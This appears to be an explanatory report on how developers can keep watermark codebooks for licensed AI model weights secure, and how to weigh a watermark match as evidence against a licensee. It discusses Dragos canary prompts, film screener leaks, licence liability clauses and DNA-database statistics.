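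A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. The files covered the hardware and software of Google's data centres, not model weights. But Ding's job gave him access to confidential material, and prosecutors said he copied it for almost a year. If an employee took a customer's marked copy in the same way and posted it, the mark would point to the customer.

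The evidence on intruders is thinner. The newsletter repeats reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor, which does not mean the group copied the weights. Internal messages, however, are a place where an employee might paste a codeword or a password.

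RAND's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo et al.) argues that market forces alone will not produce enough security, partly because AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems. This applies to framing, where the accused licensee would bear much of the harm from a break-in at the developer.

### Why the codebook is easier to steal than the weights

Many of the defences that RAND recommends work because weights are huge. At SL4, for example, hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At one megabit per second, a 140 GB copy of a 70-billion-weight model would take 13 days to get out, but a 250 KB codebook, which holds 10,000-bit codewords for 200 recipients, would take two seconds.

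A single codeword is smaller still. A 10,000-bit codeword written in hexadecimal takes 2,500 characters, or about one printed page, which an employee could photograph. Codewords in Liu and colleagues' scheme have only eight digits and are easy to memorise. RAND gives a similar reason for focusing on a model's weights rather than its architecture, which is so much smaller that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer".

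*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's framework to protect the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. It notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these secrets. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which limits where a complete secret exists and who may see it. This approach suits a codebook better than the rules for weights do. A codebook is also easier to protect than design knowledge because it can be kept in a single file, while design knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories.

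### What to keep after delivery

Once the recipients have their copies, the developer has to decide what to store. The comparison below uses the same 200 recipients and 140 GB model.

If the developer keeps every finished copy, it has 28 TB of files. Besides reading the codeword from a leaked model, it can then compare the model weight by weight with each stored file, which may help when the mark is badly damaged. But anyone who takes one of those files can leak it, and the mark will point to the recipient.

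Deleting the marked copies gives little protection while the developer still has the unmarked model, the codewords and the marking tool. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, adding the same eight adapters to the same base weights produces the same copy again. Karim and colleagues fine-tune each copy, so a second run with different random choices would produce slightly different weights, but the tracer would read the same codeword from them.

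Even destroying the codebook may not be enough. A program can generate a codebook from a seed, a short starting number for its random choices, and anyone with the seed and the program can generate it again. Karim and colleagues use fixed seeds so that others can reproduce their experiments, which is good research practice, but a developer issuing real copies would want random numbers that nobody can reproduce.

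A developer could go further and keep only a hash of each delivered file. A hash is a short digest, typically 32 bytes, that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. The 200 hashes take up 6.4 KB, and nobody can rebuild a copy from them. But they identify a leaked file only if the leaker has not altered it. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model was a quantised version, so a hash of the original file would not have matched it. The developer also couldn't replace a recipient's lost copy with an identical one. It would have to issue a copy with a new codeword, and the recipient might then hold two differently marked copies.

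The remaining option is to split the codebook with an outside custodian. For each bit of a codeword, the developer stores a random bit, and the custodian stores the same bit if the codeword has a 0 and the opposite bit if it has a 1. Each file alone is random noise, but together they restore every codeword. Alternatively, the developer can store half of the positions and the custodian the other half. The developer can then trace leaks alone, but with less power. With 200 recipients and a roster-wide false-accusation rate of 0.001, the simple length estimate for Tardos codes implies that 10,000 bits are enough for coalitions of about twelve, and 5,000 bits for coalitions of about nine.

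| Policy | What the developer stores | Leaks it can trace | Who could recreate Birch's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the copies | 28 TB, plus the codebook | Altered and merged copies | Anyone who takes one file |
| Keep the codewords | 250 KB, plus the model and the marking tool | Altered and merged copies | Anyone who reaches all three |
| Keep only file hashes | 6.4 KB, plus the model | Unaltered copies | Nobody, if everything else is really gone |
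| Split every bit of the codebook | 250 KB of noise, plus the model and the marking tool | Altered and merged copies, if the custodian helps | The developer and the custodian together, or anyone who recorded the codeword during marking |

Keeping only hashes protects recipients best but is almost useless against a leaker who rounds the weights. Splitting the codebook and deleting the finished copies looks like the best compromise. It protects the codewords in storage but not during marking, because the marking tool needs the whole codeword while it runs.

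### When the codebook leaks

The limit on false accusations in a Tardos code depends on the premise that a leaked model contains no information about an innocent recipient's codeword beyond the biases. Karim and colleagues describe which disclosures threaten that premise. They assume that a recipient can estimate its own codeword from its copy. This may help that recipient remove its mark, but it does not harm anyone else. If the full codebook and the biases leak, the premise may fail for every recipient. Someone who knows a recipient's codeword may be able to imitate that recipient's mark in a model that did not come from its copy.

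The certificate that Karim and colleagues compute covers only the arithmetic, so it cannot detect this. A judge who sees a valid certificate still has to ask who could have known the codeword.

A developer can't repair the damage from a stolen codebook, because it can't change the marks in copies that recipients already have. It can limit the damage in advance by drawing a new codebook for each model it releases, so that a breach affects only one model. Knowing when the breach occurred also helps. If a leaked copy was public before anyone could have copied the codebook, the breach does not weaken the evidence from that copy's mark. Developers rarely learn the exact date of a theft, so they would need good records of every time someone opened the codebook.

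### Sealing codewords at enrolment

A developer can seal the codebook before any copy goes out by combining each codeword with a fresh random number, hashing the result and giving the hash to a judge or notary. After a leak, the developer reveals the codeword and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, someone could find a short codeword from its hash by trying every possibility. The scheme of Liu and colleagues has about 1.7 million possible codewords, which a computer could hash in seconds.

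Karim and colleagues seal each recipient's entry separately, so the developer can open Birch's without revealing Cedar's. In their design, the judge already holds the means to open the seals. Because opening a seal requires the codeword itself, a judge who could open all 200 would in effect have a second codebook to guard. It would be safer to give the judge only the seals and have the developer open an entry only when its recipient is accused.

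The developer also has to fix the reading procedure in advance. In ZK-Trace each bit depends on a set of coefficients, and a developer that could choose them after seeing the leaked model could read any codeword from it. Karim and colleagues therefore have the judge check the registered set-up as well as the seal. Their adjudication test succeeded in all ten trials, but their software only checks that the seal opens correctly. They say the judge in a real deployment would have to recompute the score and the set-up from the evidence.

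Even with a sound seal, the developer can write Birch's true codeword into a second copy. The seal then opens correctly and the score passes, and the evidence against Birch may look more convincing because the developer sealed it.

### Signed delivery receipts

A delivery mix-up can lead to a false accusation even if the developer is honest. If someone sends Birch the file meant for Cedar, and Birch leaks it, the seals and the score will point to Cedar. The developer can catch this mistake by reading the mark from each file just before sending it.

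The developer should also record what it sent. On delivery, Birch can hash the file it receives and sign a receipt listing the hash, the date and the copy's seal, and the developer can countersign. According to Karim and colleagues, a random number supplied by the recipient could not replace the receipt, because it does not prove delivery.

The hash in the receipt could also help to clear Birch. If Birch keeps the original file, a judge can check it against the receipt, read its mark, and compare the rest of its weights with those of the leaked model. A scheme that fine-tunes each copy leaves small random differences between two copies with the same codeword. If the leaked model carries the codeword of Birch's file but lacks its incidental details, somebody probably made a second copy.

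Nobody seems to have tested such a comparison, and it would fail if the leaker had retrained the model heavily. The comparison cannot help Birch against a developer that saved the delivered file or the random choices that produced it. It also gives no protection if the scheme adds fixed adapters, because all copies with the same codeword are then identical.

### Access logs

Even RAND's lowest security level calls for a log of access to sensitive files. SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs and an automated search for anomalies in them. A recipient needs to know whether the developer could rewrite the log after a leak.

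In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match unless that person recomputes them all. The developer can expose even a full recomputation by sending the newest hash to its recipients every evening. An insider could then rewrite undetected only the entries made since the last hash was sent.

With 200 recipients, the log should show 200 runs of the marking tool, plus one for each replacement copy requested. An extra run with Birch's codeword would be strong evidence in Birch's favour. Finding no extra run would be much weaker evidence against Birch, because an insider could copy the model, the tool and the codeword to another machine and run the tool there. A complete log should at least show who opened those three files.

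Logs also record which account or badge was used, but someone other than its owner may have used it. According to Mint, prosecutors alleged that an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China promoting his own company. An employee who wanted to frame a recipient could likewise use a colleague's account.

### Separating marking from tracing

In ZK-Trace a single tracer marks the copies, reads the leaked model and scores the recipients. A developer can divide these jobs among three groups of staff:

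- **Markers** run the marking tool. It fetches the codeword from a protected store and never displays it.
- **Readers** recover the bits from a suspect model and never see the codebook.
- **Scorers** hold the codebook and compare the recovered bits with each codeword. They have no access to the unmarked model or the marking tool.

Separating the staff who mark copies from the staff who score leaks makes it harder for one insider to frame a recipient, because the markers can't look up a codeword and the scorers can't produce a marked copy. The developer should also require approval from two groups before the marking tool runs, in line with the rule RAND introduces at SL3.

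Separating readers from scorers protects innocent recipients even when everyone is honest. Readers who have never seen the codebook can't pick the reading that best fits one recipient, and if they submit only one reading, the scorers can't either. The scorers can work with numbers in place of names, so that they learn whether recipient 87 passed the threshold before anyone looks up who that is.

This division fails if the groups conspire or if one manager can override all three. A small developer may not have enough staff for it. If the base model is public, as with Llama, keeping the scorers away from the unmarked weights achieves nothing, because anyone can download them.

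### Leaving the codebook with an outsider

A developer can hand the whole codebook to an outside custodian, such as an escrow company, which is much easier than handing over weights. The custodian draws the codewords, so the developer has no earlier version to keep, and releases one to the marking tool each time the developer issues a copy. When a suspect model appears, the developer reads its bits and sends them to the custodian, which returns the names of any recipients above the threshold without needing the model itself.

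Even with outside custody of the codebook, the developer could record each codeword as the tool uses it. Only protocols in which the developer never holds the finished copy prevent this. But if the developer has kept no codewords, an intruder who breaks in after delivery will find none there, and neither will an employee who turns against the company after the copies have gone out.

The custodian also becomes a target. If it works for many developers, one break-in could expose all their codebooks, and if it goes out of business, there may be nobody left who can trace a leak. The developer can limit both problems by encrypting the codebook and giving the key to a second custodian, with a spare copy of each in a safe place, but tracing a leak then requires both custodians.

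The custodian can also enforce the error budget by counting requests. A developer under pressure to find a culprit may want to test more models than planned, or to send several readings of the same model until one matches somebody. The custodian can refuse requests beyond the 50 that the threshold allowed for, or raise the threshold before answering the next one.

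## Finding out whether a recipient leaked its copy or was robbed

If the developer has kept its own files safe and a leaked model matches Birch's codeword in all 128 positions, the leak almost certainly came from Birch's copy. But the match doesn't show whether a manager at Birch posted the file or a burglar did. To learn that, the developer has to find out what happened to the file after delivery.

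### Who can reach a recipient's copy

Few companies keep a large model on one machine under one person's control. Birch might store the weights on its own server, run them on machines it rents from a cloud host, pay a backup firm to copy its disks every night, and send the file to a subsidiary abroad. Birch's administrators can open the file, and so can a contractor hired to tune the model. Administrators at the host and the backup firm can too, unless Birch encrypted the file and kept the key. An intruder who breaks into any of these companies gains the same access.

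Staff can also let outsiders in by accident. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that a technical employee of xAI had exposed a key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key gave access to private language models that appeared to be custom-made for working with internal data from Elon Musk's companies. It gave access to an interface to the models, not to their weights, but an employee could expose the password to a storage server in the same way.

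### Traces in the leaked file

Companies often hold several versions of a model, and the version that leaks can rule out some of these people. Suppose Birch tunes its copy on its own data every month and stores the results as follows:

| Place | Versions |
|---|---|
| Birch's server | The original file and every tuned version, at 16 bits per weight |
| Backup firm | The same files as Birch's server |
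| Cloud host | The latest tuned version only, rounded to 4 bits |
| Subsidiary | The original file |
| Contractor | February's tuned version, at 16 bits |

The developer can start by comparing the leaked file's hash with the one on Birch's delivery receipt. If they match, the file is an unaltered original. The cloud host and the contractor never had that version, so the file came from Birch's server, the backup firm, the subsidiary or a duplicate at the developer. Large models usually come as a set of files, and a leaker may have changed only some of them, so each file is worth hashing.

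The leaked model's number format can rule out the cloud host's rounded file as the source, but can't confirm it. If the rounding step is 0.05, weights of 0.29 and 0.31 both become 0.30, and nobody can recover the originals from the rounded file. A leaked model at full 16-bit precision therefore can't have come from that file. A leaked 4-bit model could have come from it, or from anyone who had the 16-bit file and rounded it. Birch can narrow this down by comparing the leaked model with the file its host was running. An exact match suggests that the host's file was the source, though someone else could have produced the same file with the same popular tool and its default settings.

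Local fine-tuning is more revealing. If the leaked model contains the changes Birch made in February, it came from Birch's server, the backup firm or the contractor, and probably not from the developer, which never had the tuned version unless Birch shared it. To test this, an examiner subtracts the original weights from the leaked weights and from Birch's February weights, then calculates how strongly the two sets of changes correlate. For a billion weights with unrelated changes, the correlation would typically be around 0.00003, so even a correlation of 0.01 would stand out. However, two companies that tune the same model on similar data may make similar changes, so the examiner should also compare the leaked model with versions tuned independently of Birch.

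Knowing which version leaked narrows down when the copy could have left. If Birch finished February's version on 10 February and the model appeared online on 2 May, the copy left between those dates. A contractor who lost access on 1 March is therefore a possible source, but would be an unlikely one if April's version had leaked.

### Traces on the recipient's systems

A 140 GB model takes about 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, and a company that records its network traffic can look for an outgoing transfer of that size to an unfamiliar address. This search will miss a leaker who used a portable drive, and a nightly backup may hide a transfer of similar size.

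Birch's access logs have the same weakness as the developer's, because the owner of an account may not be the person who used it. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* explains that thieves look for session tokens (the small files that keep a user logged in) because replaying one often bypasses the login. If a thief replayed a Birch engineer's token, the log would attribute the thief's actions to the engineer.

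Network addresses are little better as evidence of identity. The security blog rud.is (2026) tracked one operator who used six addresses in six days to steal cloud credentials, all on machines rented from Google in places from Tokyo to South Carolina. The operator's script also rotated through dozens or hundreds of forged user-agents, the labels programs use to identify themselves to websites.

An intruder may still behave differently from an engineer who wants to leak the model and already knows where it is. Someone who has just broken in usually has to look around, so logs may show the same account listing storage folders, searching for passwords and creating new users. If the intruder also took files that have nothing to do with the model, a robbery is more plausible. None of this is conclusive, since an insider could stage a break-in and an intruder could have inside help.

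Recipients can prepare for this by planting bait. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* proposes hiding alarms, called canaries, in model files to detect unauthorised access. These alarms work only in file formats that can run code when opened, and many companies avoid those formats for safety. Birch could instead put a different fake password next to each stored copy. If someone tried the password from the backup firm's folder, Birch would know to investigate that copy. A thief who took only the weights would not trigger the alarm.

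Much of this evidence is out of the developer's reach:

| Evidence | What the developer can check alone | What it needs from the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Whether the leaked file matches the delivery receipt | Which places held the original |
| Number format | The precision of the leaked model | Which versions each place held |
| Fine-tuning | Whether the weights differ from the delivered ones | The tuned versions, for comparison |
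| Timing | When the model first appeared in public | When the recipient made each version and gave or withdrew access |
| Access logs | Nothing | The logs, including those of its suppliers |
| Signs of intrusion | Whether other recipients' copies leaked too | A forensic examination of its systems |

Birch therefore controls most of the records that could clear or incriminate it. Missing logs could mean that a guilty recipient deleted them or that an innocent one never kept any. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that Permiso Security examined several organisations where intruders had used stolen Amazon keys to run language models. None had turned on full logging, and the default logs left out prompts and replies, so the victims couldn't see what the intruders had done. Permiso then leaked a key of its own with logging turned on.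 Someone used it within minutes, and Permiso logged more than 75,000 successful requests over two days.

Missing logs are therefore weak evidence of guilt unless the recipient had agreed to keep them. The developer can require this in the licence, with a minimum storage period, and the parties can name in advance an outside forensic firm they both trust. Records held by the cloud host are also useful because Birch can't easily alter them.

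### Bait keys that led to robbed hosts

An experiment with planted secrets illustrates how often the source of a leak and the culprit differ. From July to November 2026, the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos sent AI prompts that each contained their own fake secrets, or canary tokens, including working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, 2026). When a stranger used a key, Dragos could trace it to the exact prompt, much as a codeword leads a developer to a source copy. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), by Dragos's chief research officer HD Moore, reports that Dragos sent two million of these prompts and found three breaches of providers, theft of prompts and ignored privacy settings.

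In the largest theft, Dragos had sent a couple of hundred keys during short periods in late October, each in a single request to a single provider. Somebody stole every request sent in those periods. An investigator who only traced the keys to the provider would have accused it of misusing its customers' secrets. Dragos concluded that an attacker had broken in. It found the same at two other providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them.

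The thieves' next actions supported that conclusion. They tested some keys within hours, listed storage folders, searched for more passwords and tried to add users of their own. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos suspects that the attacker copied requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation and that nobody has confirmed the cause. Secrets sent to two different providers were also used almost immediately from the same rented server, which suggests that one attacker had robbed both.

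The same reasoning applies to weights. If Birch's and Cedar's copies appear online on the same day from the same account, the two firms may have conspired, or one thief may have robbed both firms or a cloud host they share. The thief may also have taken both copies from the developer, so the developer should check its own archive.

In other cases the recipients were to blame. Sellers on an AI marketplace offered models at the lowest price, turned on request logging and read the logs. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* notes that they needed only standard logging tools. Their use of the secrets also looked different, with one person on a home broadband line in France typing in stolen passwords by hand.

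Dragos also reported that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had fetched secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Twenty-four days after one prompt was sent, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had the stored prompt. A developer can take the same precaution when it first contacts a recipient, by holding back details that only someone with the leaked file or the theft records would know.

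Even tracing a secret to one provider was not fully reliable. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes that requests took through the network of AI services, and several hundred passed through a system it couldn't identify. A prompt sent to one company could therefore have leaked from another that the sender had never heard of. Some links also got visits months after Dragos sent them, so a long delay before a leak surfaces doesn't clear anyone who had access early.

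Dragos has not named the three breached providers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, dropped three providers on 22 November, but neither company has said whether they are the same three. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that three companies posted disclosures of their own but does not link these to the removals, so matching any of these groups would be guesswork.

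### A film disc that the named recipient says he never saw

Film studios have marked individual copies for longer than AI developers have. Before the annual awards, they send voters and executives copies of new films, known as screeners. In December 2015, the piracy group Hive-CM8 posted Quentin Tarantino's *The Hateful Eight*. The copy's watermark matched a disc sent to Andrew Kosove, co-chief executive of the production company Alcon Entertainment, according to The Guardian's *The Hateful Eight piracy leak traced to DVD sent to Hollywood producer* (2015).

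Kosove said that he had never seen the disc, promised to cooperate with the FBI and announced his own investigation. Techdirt's *Hateful Eight Pirated From The Inside, Widely Available* quotes a report that an office assistant had signed for the disc and that FBI agents were visiting Alcon to establish who had held it and when. Business Insider's *The leak of Quentin Tarantino's latest movie has been traced back* stressed that there was no evidence that Kosove was involved in the leak. Reports from those days did not explain how the disc, or a copy of it, reached the pirates.

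The tracing may have worked perfectly. The studio's list named Kosove, but the disc went to his office, and the assistant's signature showed only that it had arrived there. TheWrap still identified him by his job in its headline, *FBI Traces Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener to Alcon Executive*. A developer can reduce this harm by recording the company and delivery address in its codebook instead of the name of the manager who signed the licence.

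Hive-CM8 also had more films to release, and LAist quotes its promise to "do them all one after each other". If those films came from screeners sent to different people, a theft from a courier or a mail room would explain the collection better than a series of disloyal recipients. The marks in the films could have identified the recipients, and a delivery route shared by otherwise unconnected recipients would have supported the theft explanation.

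### A recipient who passed his copies on

Carmine Caridi, an actor and member of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, was a more culpable recipient. Several films that had appeared online carried watermarks from screener tapes, and the studios had sent most of those tapes to Caridi, according to the US Department of Justice. Investigators then found that for at least three years he had supplied almost every screener he received, about 60 films a year, to Russell Sprague, a man in Illinois. They searched Sprague's home under a warrant.

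A thief could have taken one tape from Caridi's letterbox, but repeated matches pointed to someone with regular access to his tapes. That could still have been a friend or a housemate. Only the investigation established that Caridi himself had sent them. Sprague, whom the FBI arrested in January 2004, made the illegal copies. The Los Angeles Times' *Actor, Friend Sued Over 'Screener' Piracy* reports that Warner Bros. and Columbia Pictures sued both men, along with ten unidentified people they suspected of helping.

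In November 2004 the court ordered Caridi to pay Warner Bros. $300,000, the maximum of $150,000 for each of two films. Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004) says that he had also violated a signed agreement with the Academy about the use of screeners. According to The Hollywood Reporter, Judge Stephen Wilson called Caridi's conduct "particularly egregious" because it was deliberate.

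But the judgment is a poor precedent for the reliability of watermark evidence. Caridi never responded to the lawsuit, and Wilson's *Order re: Motion for Default Judgment* decided the case without him. In a default judgment, an American court generally accepts the plaintiff's factual claims, except about the amount of damages. So nobody cross-examined the studio about how reliably it had read the watermarks or recorded who got which tape.

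### Identifying a source and proving responsibility

In 2018, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered the difference between the source of illegal copying and the person responsible for it in *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales*. The owner of the film *The Cobbler* had traced illegal copying to an internet address, which the internet provider's records linked to a subscriber named Thomas Gonzales. He ran an adult care home, where residents and visitors could use the connection. The film company's lawyers questioned him and learned little about who had copied the film, but still sued him.

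The appeals court upheld the dismissal. It held that the company had to allege more than Gonzales's being the subscriber to make it plausible that he was the infringer, because several people could use the same address. The company also argued that he was liable for failing to stop others from misusing the connection, but the court rejected this because there was no claim that he had encouraged anyone to infringe. It also let stand an award of about $17,000 in legal fees against the company.

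Like an internet address, a codeword identifies an access point that several people may share. A developer with a marked copy would still be in a stronger position than the film company, because Birch is a business that accepted a valuable file under contract and can say exactly who had permission to open it, while Gonzales ran a home with visitors. No court appears to have ruled on marked weights, so it is unclear how much evidence beyond the match a judge would require before letting a lawsuit proceed.

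The claim the developer brings also matters, because copyright and trade-secret claims in the United States generally depend on what the defendant did, such as copying the weights or disclosing them improperly. If a thief took the file from Birch, the thief did those things. If an employee leaked it, Birch may be liable for acts that were part of the employee's job, but it has a better defence if the employee broke company rules for private reasons. That distinction would matter in a case like the Mistral leak, which Mistral's chief executive attributed to a customer's employee.

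### Making a recipient answer for poor security

A contract can avoid much of this difficulty. The Ninth Circuit found that copyright law did not require Gonzales to police his connection, but a licensee can promise to protect its copy and then owe damages for breaking that promise, whoever released the weights. Developers rarely publish their contracts with individual customers for closed weights, so the promises below are illustrations:

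| Birch promises | What the developer has to prove | Does Birch pay if a thief beats good security? |
|---|---|---|
| Not to disclose the weights | That Birch, or someone it answers for, released them | No |
| To take reasonable care of them | That Birch was careless and that this let the thief in | No |
| To maintain a list of security controls | That a listed control was missing and that this let the thief in | No |
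| To pay for any release of its copy | That the leaked model derives from Birch's copy | Yes |

Only the first promise requires a finding about who leaked the copy. The second and third require evidence about Birch's security, which Birch mostly holds, so a developer would also want a right to inspect its systems and logs. Under the last promise, the developer would have to prove little beyond the match.

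American law already assigns some losses from theft in a similar way. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs wire transfers, a business customer may have to bear the loss when a thief orders a payment in its name, even if the customer was not careless. This can happen if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on, and the customer can't prove that the thief's means of ordering the payment came from a source other than the customer.

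The argument for holding recipients liable is that nobody else can protect the copy once it has left the developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that better security would cost Birch $200,000 a year and cut the annual chance of theft from 2% to 0.5%. A leak would cost the developer $40 million and Birch $4 million. The security would save the developer an average of $600,000 a year but Birch only $60,000, so Birch has no financial reason to pay for it. If Birch also owed the developer $10 million after a theft, its average saving would rise to $210,000 a year and the security would be worth buying. Birch could pass on some of the cost by insuring itself or by claiming against a careless cloud host, although hosts often limit their liability.

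One objection is that making Birch pay punishes the victim of a crime. This objection is strongest when Birch could not have prevented the theft. Few customers could reach RAND's SL5, for example. If a state's hackers would have got in however much Birch spent on security, making Birch pay does not prevent the theft and only moves the loss to a company that may be less able to bear it.

Making a recipient pay after any theft also gives it a reason not to report one and to let its logs expire. The developer would then lose the warning and the evidence it needs to find the thief. A licence can counter this by reducing the payment for a recipient that promptly reports a break-in and hands over its records.

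A promise to pay for any release is particularly dangerous for an innocent recipient, because it removes the inquiry that might clear the recipient. Birch would have to pay even if the match came from colluders or from the developer's own duplicate. A dishonest developer could also profit from framing a customer. A licence with such a clause should at least let Birch contest whether the leaked model came from its copy and make the developer account for its own files.

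The list of controls seems the fairest of the four arrangements. Birch knows in advance what it has to do, an outside auditor can check its compliance before any theft, and a company that did everything on the list owes nothing if a thief gets in anyway. The list has to be based on realistic attackers, and the licence should cap the damages so that one missing control can't bankrupt a small customer. The licence should also require the developer to show that the missing control contributed to the theft, so that Birch doesn't owe millions for an expired password on a machine the thief never touched.

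## Deciding whether the evidence supports an accusation

A licence can set in advance what Birch owes after a theft, but someone must first decide whether the evidence against Birch is good enough. Suppose a developer has 1,000 recipients and a per-recipient false-positive rate of 0.0001. It compares a leaked model with every recipient's codeword, and only Birch's passes the threshold. The developer's lawyer argues that an innocent recipient had one chance in 10,000 of matching, so there is only one chance in 10,000 that Birch is innocent.

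Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The per-recipient rate is the probability of a match if Birch's copy is not the source. The lawyer needs the probability that Birch's copy is not the source given that it matched, which can be very different. If the developer tested models that a competitor had trained from scratch, about one in ten would match some recipient by chance. The lawyer could make the same argument about each of those matches, even though all of them would be false.

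### Turning a match into odds

*Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1996 report on DNA evidence, sets out the correct calculation. The prior odds are the odds that two samples have the same source before anyone considers the match. These are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the match is if the samples have the same source than if they don't. For example, prior odds of 1 to 2 and a likelihood ratio of 10,000 give odds of 5,000 to 1.

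Birch's likelihood ratio is also 10,000 if the true source always matches, because a match is then certain if Birch's copy is the source and has a probability of 0.0001 if it isn't. But Birch's prior odds are far lower than 1 to 2. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the leaked model derives from one of the copies on its roster, and has no reason to suspect one recipient more than another. Birch's prior probability is then 0.05%, or odds of 1 to 1,999, and the match raises the odds to only about 5 to 1.

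None of the other 999 recipients' copies matched, which rules them out as the source. Together they had held almost half of the prior probability, so ruling them out doubles the odds that the leak came from Birch's copy, to 10 to 1. The chance that the match is false is therefore one in 11, not one in 10,000.

Birch's lawyer can make the opposite mistake, the defendant's fallacy. In the National Academies' example, about 100 people in a metropolitan area share the DNA profile found at a crime scene, and the defence concludes that the suspect has only a 1% chance of being the source. This ignores the evidence that led the police to the suspect. Birch's lawyer might similarly argue that about 100 of a million random codewords would match the leaked model. But the developer issued only 1,000 codewords and compared them all with the model, and only Birch's matched.

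### The dispute over searches of DNA databases

A better argument for Birch's lawyer is that a developer who searches 1,000 codewords has 1,000 chances to find a match. Forensic scientists had the same dispute in the 1990s, when police began to find suspects by searching databases of DNA profiles.

The National Research Council gave two different answers about how to use a match found by searching a DNA database. In its first report, in 1992, it recommended that investigators use the match only as a reason to test further parts of the suspect's DNA, and that the jury hear only about the further tests (Donnelly and Friedman, 1999, *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*). If the first match had a one in 10 million probability of occurring by chance and the second had a one in a million probability, the expert could report only one in a million, although the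 probability of matching on both by chance was one in 10 trillion.

The 1996 report let the jury hear about the first match but advised multiplying its probability by the number of profiles in the database. A match probability of one in a million then becomes one in 1,000 after a search of 1,000 profiles. The National Academies compare a search to repeated coin tosses. Twenty heads from twenty coins would be good evidence that the coins are biased, since the chance with fair coins is about one in a million, but anyone who repeats the experiment often enough will eventually see it with fair coins.

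Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, argued that a single match found by searching a database is slightly stronger evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected, because the search also eliminates other people. If the database contained everyone on earth and exactly one person matched, that person would have to be the source, assuming the laboratory had made no mistake. Multiplying the match probability by the size of the database would make this evidence worthless, because some match was certain. The rule would also let a defence lawyer demand a search of a large database and then claim that finding no one else had weakened the case.

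*The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003) notes that Balding and Donnelly and the statistician Anders Stockmarr reached opposite conclusions even though both used likelihood ratios. They could do so because they were comparing different hypotheses. One asks whether the source is anywhere in the database, and the other asks whether the source is the person who matched. For the developer's search, the two calculations run as follows:

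| | Is the source on the roster? | Is Birch's copy the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the search | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,999 |
| Likelihood ratio of the search result | 10 | 19,990 |
| Odds after the search | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The likelihood ratio in the first column, 1/(1,000 × 0.0001), includes division by the number of recipients. In the second column, the number of recipients lowers the prior odds instead. Both calculations must end at the same odds because a lone match leaves Birch's copy as the only possible source on the roster.

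A judge has to take the number of recipients into account exactly once. If the developer presents the ratio of 10,000 as though Birch had been the only suspect from the start, the developer leaves that number out. If Birch's lawyer starts from odds of 1 to 1,999 and then also divides the ratio by 1,000, the lawyer counts the number twice and gets odds of about 1 to 200 or lower.

Donnelly and Friedman side with the second column because a court tries one defendant, not the whole database. But they accept that the overall case may be weaker when a search produced the suspect, because there may be no other evidence against that person and the match may influence what investigators find later. Once the developer knows that Birch matched, a large overnight transfer from Birch's network may look suspicious, although a dozen other recipients may have similar transfers in their logs.

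### A formula for the roster

Let r be the prior probability that the leaked model derives from a copy on the roster, N the number of recipients and e the per-recipient rate. Assume for now that the true source always matches, that nobody merged copies, and that all recipients are equally likely sources. Any duplicate of Birch's copy that the developer kept counts as Birch's copy. A lone match with Birch can then happen in two ways:

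- Birch's copy is the source, which has probability r/N.
- The source is not on the roster and Birch matches by chance, which has probability (1 − r) × e.

If another recipient's copy were the source, that recipient would have matched as well. In both cases the other 999 recipients also have to avoid a chance match, but that probability is the same in each and cancels out. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

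odds that Birch's copy is the source = r / ((1 − r) × N × e).

The National Academies recommend showing the result for a range of priors, because jurors, not expert witnesses, should judge the other evidence. The table does this for 1,000 recipients, first with e = 0.0001 and then with e = 1 in 50 million, the value used to set the threshold in the earlier example.

| Prior probability that the source is on the roster | Odds at e = 0.0001 | Odds at e = one in 50 million |
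|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 10 | 505 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 5,600 to 1 |
| 50% | 10 to 1 | 50,000 to 1 |
| 90% | 90 to 1 | 450,000 to 1 |

The prior depends largely on how the developer found the model. If the developer scans every new upload to a sharing site, nearly all of the uploads are unrelated to its own model, and even 1% may be too high. If a model has the same unusual architecture as the developer's own and gives the same odd replies, 90% may be reasonable. The prior should rarely be 100%, because the source might be the developer's unmarked model or a copy issued under an older codebook.

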